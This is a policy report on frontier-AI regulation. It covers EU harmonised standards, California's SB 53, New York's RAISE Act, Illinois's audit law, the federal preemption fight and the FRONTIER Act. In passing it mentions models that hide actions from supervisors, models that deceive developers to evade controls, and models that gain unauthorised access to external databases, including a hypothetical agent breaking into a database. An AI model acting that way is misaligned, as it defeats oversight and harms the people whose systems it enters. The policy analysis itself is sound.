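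EN 18286 is the European standard on quality management systems for the EU AI Act. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*, and CEN and CENELEC published the final text in July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard was more than a year late, but the original deadline was optimistic. Such standards usually take three to five years and only two were available, according to *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, a set of slides from the committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. EN 18286 took a little over three years.

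The content of the standards caused some of the delay. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 chose not to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, so it could not simply adopt an international text. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

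In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared this would undermine consensus. The measures have not yet had the intended result, since the other standards were still in development when that quarter began.

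The committee has no power to change a law, but its delay was one reason why lawmakers used the AI Omnibus to postpone the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead. In February the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the remaining standards are late again.

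### Whether any standard covers loss of control

None of the major standards that Portail Qualité lists, published or in development, is about loss of control over an AI model. The closest are unfinished standards on human oversight, AI testing, generative AI risks and the data an incident report should contain. A standard on human oversight can help ensure that a hospital employee can overrule a diagnostic tool, but it is much less likely to help with a model that hides its actions from its supervisors.

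Article 40 would also give a presumption of conformity to providers of general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026, according to Marcelin. In the meantime, the Code of Practice covers the models' severe risks. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, but it is a general policy document with no test that a model could pass or fail.

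The gap is understandable, because European standards bodies say that a standard should rest on "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", and researchers do not yet agree on how to measure whether a model would escape human control. If a committee chose a test today, it might give companies a legal presumption of safety based on a poor method. Standards could come sooner for more settled parts of the problem, such as how to protect a model's weights from theft or what to include in an incident report.

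### Arguments for and against relying on standards

Supporters of standards point first to expertise. Few legislators could specify how to log an AI system's actions, and the engineers who can do it mostly work in industry. The Commission makes this argument in its reply to the Ombudsman and adds that companies have good reason to take part because they are the main users of standards.

Standards also cross borders more easily than laws. One European standard replaces conflicting national ones in 34 countries, and a company can show the same ISO certificate to customers in Japan and Brazil. The third argument, that standards are faster to produce than laws, has less support from the European record. The AI Act took three years from proposal to publication, and EN 18286 took about as long from the Commission's request. Standards may be quicker to revise than laws, but CEN and CENELEC can wait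 up to five years to review theirs, which is a long time in frontier AI.

The main objection is that companies have too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large firms dominate the work on AI standards. The Commission replied that, in a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the Commission holds no official statistics, the survey results are behind a login, and an "independent" expert may have corporate clients. Outsiders cannot check the survey's figure because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

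Other groups do have some influence. An association of small businesses chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. A large technology company can spend far more than that on staff time. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, proposed free participation and public funding for civil society groups in each country.

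Accountability is the harder problem, because private organisations write texts with legal effects and keep their working documents confidential. The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a fair point about membership, but it does not explain why the public should not know who the members work for. In the decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

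The German edition of EN 18286 costs at least €149.80 from the national standards body, DIN (2026). This is a small expense for an AI company but an obstacle for a citizen or journalist who wants to know what compliance involves. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission reads the judgment as covering only standards that it has cited, and says it must refuse access to drafts and minutes to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Members of the public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but they cannot see the arguments made while it was being drafted.

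## California's and New York's laws on frontier developers

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically for frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise the state on an alternative. The result was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for models.

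### What SB 53 requires

The law addresses catastrophic risk. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

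A developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, stating the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, with revenues above $500 million, must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

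These large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the capabilities at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards the company will then apply, and the protection of unreleased model weights from theft. California lets each company decide what to commit to on each topic, but the company must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. Because these commitments are legally binding, companies have a reason to keep them vague. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

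Companies often use a model internally before they release it. A large developer must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. These summaries are confidential. In the documents it publishes, a company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

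### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out, so a company can partly decide when the 15 days begin.

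California defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a developer would not have to tell California that its AI agent had broken into another company's database if nobody was hurt, the damage was below $1 billion and the model did not deceive the developer.

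*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. It recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The state also gets information from employees. A developer may not punish an employee for warning the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as long as the employee had reasonable cause. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

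The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, so an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no rule is less protected.

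### What the law leaves out

SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop or delay a release. It sets no maximum level of risk, does not require an outside audit, and gives no agency the right to test a model or read the redacted parts of a framework. Earlier versions of the bill required audits and let the attorney general adjust the definitions, according to the Assembly committee. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

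The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. The EU's maximum fine, by comparison, is never below €15 million. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has duties under the law but faces no civil penalty for ignoring them, because the penalty section applies only to large developers.

There is a reasonable case for this restraint. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi et al. add that SB 53 should generate evidence for later policy. The argument depends on the state receiving useful evidence, so the narrow definition of an incident matters more than the small fines.

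### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

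The amendment replaced most of the act with language from California's law, including its thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. It removed the ban on risky releases. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The text published by the New York State Senate still differs from California's in several ways.

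| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
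| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer chooses | Quarterly, or as the office agrees |
| Registration | None | Required of large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| First public summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's both because it is shorter and because it starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred. The developer therefore cannot easily gain time by prolonging an internal investigation.

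From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is more like registration than licensing, because the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that does not file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, though the state may have other remedies. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

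New York's office can also write rules, whereas California's can do little more than accept equivalent federal incident reporting. Governor Hochul has said New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act lets the office write rules to implement its provisions and mentions extra reporting and publication requirements. A rule about how companies must build or run their models would stretch that power, giving developers good grounds to challenge it.

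### Illinois, Utah and other states

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier AI developers and the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its maximum penalties match New York's, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

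Under an engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, including with its own framework, and the developer publishes the report with redactions within 30 days. As with an ISO certificate, a developer could pass by following a lax framework. The audit would still catch a developer that ignored a strict framework, which outsiders could not easily detect.

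Similarly, California Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed one law that creates a framework for independent AI audits and another that sets up a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Utah's House Bill 286, which did not become law, would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected whistleblowers. The child-protection plan would have gone beyond California's focus on catastrophic risk. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

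Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers offer the same models nationwide. That standard would end if Congress preempted the state laws.

### Results so far

SB 53's most visible result is a set of published frameworks, but the law is only partly responsible for them. According to its own text, the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, though not consistently. Now a large developer that drops or ignores its framework breaks the law.

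Nobody outside the companies has to check whether the frameworks properly cover the ten topics. California's emergency office must review incident reports, but the law does not require it to review frameworks. The first routine checks may come from New York, where a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state's office review frameworks, according to The Paypers. Illinois's audits follow in 2028. Until then, the public has to judge the frameworks without seeing the parts the companies have redacted.

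The number of incidents developers have reported to California is also unknown, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. In the law's early days, according to Mondaq, the emergency office had only interim contact details instead of a proper reporting system. A low number in the summary would therefore not prove that few incidents had occurred.

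As far as is publicly known, California's attorney general had not sued a developer under SB 53 by early December 2026. New York has been preparing to enforce its law. Its supervising office, DIGIT, hired its first full-time employee in September and has opened a registration portal, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

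### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

The larger problem is which models the laws cover. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold, but most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to models above it.

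| Duty in SB 53 | Which developers | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Frontier models |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Frontier models; voluntary for others |
| Internal-use summaries | Large | Frontier models |
| Protection of whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Any general-purpose model |
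| Anonymous internal channel | Large | Any general-purpose model |

If Anthropic's most capable model yet stayed below the threshold, California law would therefore not require the company to publish a transparency report for it, apply its framework to it or report incidents involving it. Anthropic may well do all this voluntarily, but the attorney general could not compel it to. The whistleblower chapter is broader because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, the law's term for general-purpose models of any size. It could therefore protect an employee on the safety team who warns the state about a danger that the company does not have to report.

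Because the legal count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a model can cross the threshold after its first stage of training. For example, if a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. If Kaplan's figures cover only the first stage, the law may apply to more Claude models than those figures indicate. The law does not specify whether a model's total includes the computation used to generate its synthetic training data, or to train a larger model whose outputs it learns from, so a company could argue that neither counts.

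A developer that has never crossed the threshold has no duties under the law. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Carnegie expected other major labs to cross the threshold soon. Some presumably have, but Kaplan's disclosure shows that a lab can keep advancing without crossing it with every new model.

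### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Legislators have also tried using training cost to decide which models to cover. SB 1047 would have combined a compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million at market prices, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model. The RAISE Act once included cost tests too, which covered some smaller models that cost as little as $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

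Cost is easier for legislators to understand than operations, but it shares the main weakness of compute, which is that a more efficient training method lowers both. Chip prices also change, so the same training run could fall below a cost threshold a year later. Regulators would need to see a company's accounts and decide which salaries, failed experiments and data purchases to include.

A test based on the company is much less likely to miss an efficient model from a rich developer. Michigan's bill, for example, would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. But such a test would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it could impose paperwork on a large company for harmless products. Any fixed threshold also imposes many new duties at once on a developer whose revenue or compute rises slightly past it.

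Covering models based on their capabilities would come closest to what the laws are meant to address. A legislature could, for example, cover any model that passes certain tests in hacking or biology. But these tests can only be run after training, and the developer would usually run them itself. A regulator could run them instead, but would need staff and access that California's Office of Emergency Services does not have under SB 53.

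The easiest fix might be to keep compute as one test for which developers the law covers, and extend the duties to every leading model from a covered company. That would cover Anthropic's smaller models, but not a developer that had never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. California could add a power to designate such developers, as the European Commission can.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. Compute and revenue thresholds fit these criteria better than capability tests do, although the department must also keep the definitions focused on the actual frontier. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature will have to vote on any new threshold.

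## The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois can regulate frontier developers only as long as Congress lets them. Since 2025, the Trump administration and much of the technology industry have tried to override state AI laws, first through Congress and then through executive action. As far as is publicly known, they had not overturned any of these laws by early December 2026, though Colorado had rewritten its law while the federal government was suing over it.

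### From the Senate vote to the FTC's proposal

The first attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans included in a large budget bill in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Seventeen Republican governors had written to congressional leaders to oppose it, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a filing by a privacy and civil liberties group. Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill later that year but dropped the idea in early December.

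On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny the states on that list any of their money from BEAD, a $42.5 billion broadband programme, that remains after they have paid for building networks. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.

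The administration also pressured states directly. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to House Bill 286, the state's frontier AI bill, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

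On 20 March the White House published a framework for legislation, which the order had also called for, and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under the order, the framework was not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

In July the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the FTC argues that a company deceives consumers if it presents an AI system as objective while secretly steering the answers towards an ideological goal. Such deception would break Section 5 of the FTC Act, so a state law that requires it would be "impliedly preempted". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that a company breaks no rule when its chatbot invents a fact because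 of technical limits, unless the company has misrepresented how often this happens. But the FTC has no test to separate a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. So do agency regulations, if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it does not override state law by itself. It can direct the attorney general to sue a state, but a court decides the case. Order 14365 reflects this limit by directing officials to act consistently with existing law and applying the broadband condition only as far as federal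 law allows. The administration therefore needs another source of legal power to override state AI laws, and it has tried several.

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The administration would have to identify a federal rule that the state law conflicts with, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety. The FTC relies on an implied conflict because the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law.

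A policy statement is weak support for that argument because it only explains how an agency interprets the law. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of a drug's label overrode state law. The FTC's case is slightly stronger because it has invited comments on its view, which the FDA had not done. However, EPIC argues that only Congress can preempt these laws and that the FTC is trying to bypass it.

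Conditional funding, unlike preemption, leaves the state law in force, but the state loses money for keeping it. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and leave states a real choice. In 2012 the Court ruled that a threat to cut off all of a state's existing Medicaid funding failed the last of these requirements.

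The broadband condition is probably not coercive, since a state can do without leftover money from one programme. Its weak point is that Congress set up BEAD to connect homes to the internet and did not mention AI laws. The order seems written to answer this objection, as it requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband networks. The administration would also have to show that Congress let it add such a condition to money already approved.

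The interstate commerce argument rests on the Constitution rather than a statute. States may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. However, a state law can affect companies elsewhere and still be valid. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork sold there. California's law on frontier developers would be hard to challenge on this ground because it treats all developers alike, and several of the largest have their headquarters in California.

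No court is known to have ruled on the administration's arguments. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed a first ruling among developments to watch.

### Colorado's law as a test case

Colorado came closest to producing a ruling. Its 2024 law covered AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In his order, Trump singled out the law, claiming it might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating groups differently.

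Suppose a bank's software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. If the software predicts repayment accurately, adjusting it to narrow the gap could make its predictions less accurate, which is the administration's concern. But the gap could also come from poor data about that group, in which case the same adjustment would make the software more accurate. The order treats the first situation as typical without giving evidence.

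Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. On 14 May, before any ruling had been made or the law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many of the safety and testing requirements. Courts generally do not rule on laws that a state has already replaced, so a decision on the main arguments became less likely. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the change, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

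The dispute continued after the rewrite. In its July statement, the FTC also objected to the new law because AI companies could still be liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*.

The FTC's theory applies only to distortions that a company keeps secret, so if the bank's supplier tells its customers that it has adjusted the software to reduce differences between groups, it deceives no one and can obey both laws. EPIC goes further, arguing that a company that ignores a state's AI law is more likely to be deceiving consumers than one that follows it. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

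The theory is even less useful against California's and New York's laws on frontier developers, which do not require developers to change a model's answers. Those laws are more at risk from a claim that forcing companies to publish safety information violates the companies' freedom of speech. Trump's order asks the Commerce Department to look for state laws that violate free speech in this way.

### The FRONTIER Act

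Congress could settle this dispute with a statute. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them keep regulating how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors.

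DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze, saying that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court.

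The sponsors then split the draft, which would otherwise have gone through as many as eight committees. Its rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. The bill restricts states on fewer subjects than the draft did, but its restrictions do not expire.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
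| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with reports at least every six months |

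In some ways the bill is tougher than the state laws. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

The yearly audit for large developers checks whether a company follows its own framework, much like the audit in Illinois. For very large developers, the verification organisation must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. There is no agreed way to measure either, so much would depend on which organisations the Commerce Department licenses and which methods it approves.

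These organisations would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but each developer would hire its own. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If one found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill would also protect them from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed caused a catastrophe. This might encourage more organisations to apply for a licence, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

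The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary finds that the danger continues. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. Neither California's nor New York's law gives officials a comparable power.

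Like California's law, the bill does not cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers keep building stronger models with less compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and decide how their own agencies buy AI. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably also remain in force, since it falls outside the three barred areas.

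The word "new" is ambiguous. A state could argue that its existing law imposes no new obligations, but the sponsors clearly meant to include current laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

The clause also covers incident reports about any AI model, while the bill would require developers to report to the federal government only about models above 10^26 operations. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports about a smaller model even though no federal rule covers it.

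Section 9 also creates a timing problem because it has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks. During that year, neither the states nor the federal government may be able to require one. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked for state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready.

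On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that switches to floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| California's rule | The FRONTIER Act's rule | Under the July text | Under floor preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year need a safety framework | They need one only if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Displaced | Probably stands |
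| Developers have 15 days to report an incident | They have 72 hours | Displaced | Displaced |

For example, a software company with $2 billion in annual revenue that spends $300 million training one frontier model, and nothing else on AI, must publish and follow a safety framework under California law. The federal bill would not require one because the company spends too little on AI. Under the July text, the company would no longer need a framework, but if the bill set only a floor, the company would probably still need one. Either version would preempt California's 15-day deadline because it is weaker than the federal one.

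Other comparisons are less clear. New York can fine a developer $3 million for a repeat violation. The bill's maximum is $1 million a day, so a violation that lasts a week could bring a $7 million fine. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compares individual rules or whole laws. Trahan's final text would need to specify who decides which law is more protective, and how.

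### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, warned that a patchwork of state laws would make the US fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. At a panel on 1 December, he gave the example of child-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he said inconsistent rules were especially costly for small businesses.

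These problems are real, but they arise mostly with other kinds of AI law. The state laws on frontier developers are largely alike and fall most heavily on large companies, which can probably manage two deadlines for incident reports. The case for preemption would be stronger if more states passed such laws and their requirements began to conflict.

CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which assumes that a single national rule would make businesses adopt AI faster, that faster adoption would make them more productive, and that the government would collect more tax as a result. CCIA chose its own figures for adoption and productivity, and if preemption speeds up adoption less than CCIA assumed, most of the savings would disappear.

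The estimate also has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. California's law on frontier developers imposes no duties on hospitals or banks that adopt AI, so preempting it would probably not affect how quickly they do so.

States reply that they acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote House Bill 286, said of the proposed three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC points out that more than 80 percent of state AI bills fail and that most deal with narrow uses. It also notes that California is among the states with the most AI laws and is still home to most American AI companies. That is only weak evidence that the laws do no harm, because those companies settled there long before the laws existed.

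The two sides are closer on frontier AI than on other subjects. Fiefia told the panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would accept a national standard if it matched the strongest state protections. A federal minimum would remove some weaker state rules but let states add stricter ones, so it would not guarantee industry the single set of rules that Schruers wants.

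### Congress after the November elections

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January they will decide which bills reach a vote, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely. They still cannot pass most laws alone, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto it.

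H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January, so someone will have to reintroduce it. Trahan may do so without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

The strictest federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The magazine Reason, which criticises the bill, reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

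States may act sooner. Democrats also gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, who won his primary for Utah's Senate in June, plans to bring back his frontier AI bill. At the December panel, neither he nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

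## US export controls on AI chips

Congress is debating a safety law, but since October 2022 the federal government has restricted who can buy the chips that train frontier models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The government's stated aim is to keep China and other rivals from using these chips to build AI for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks.

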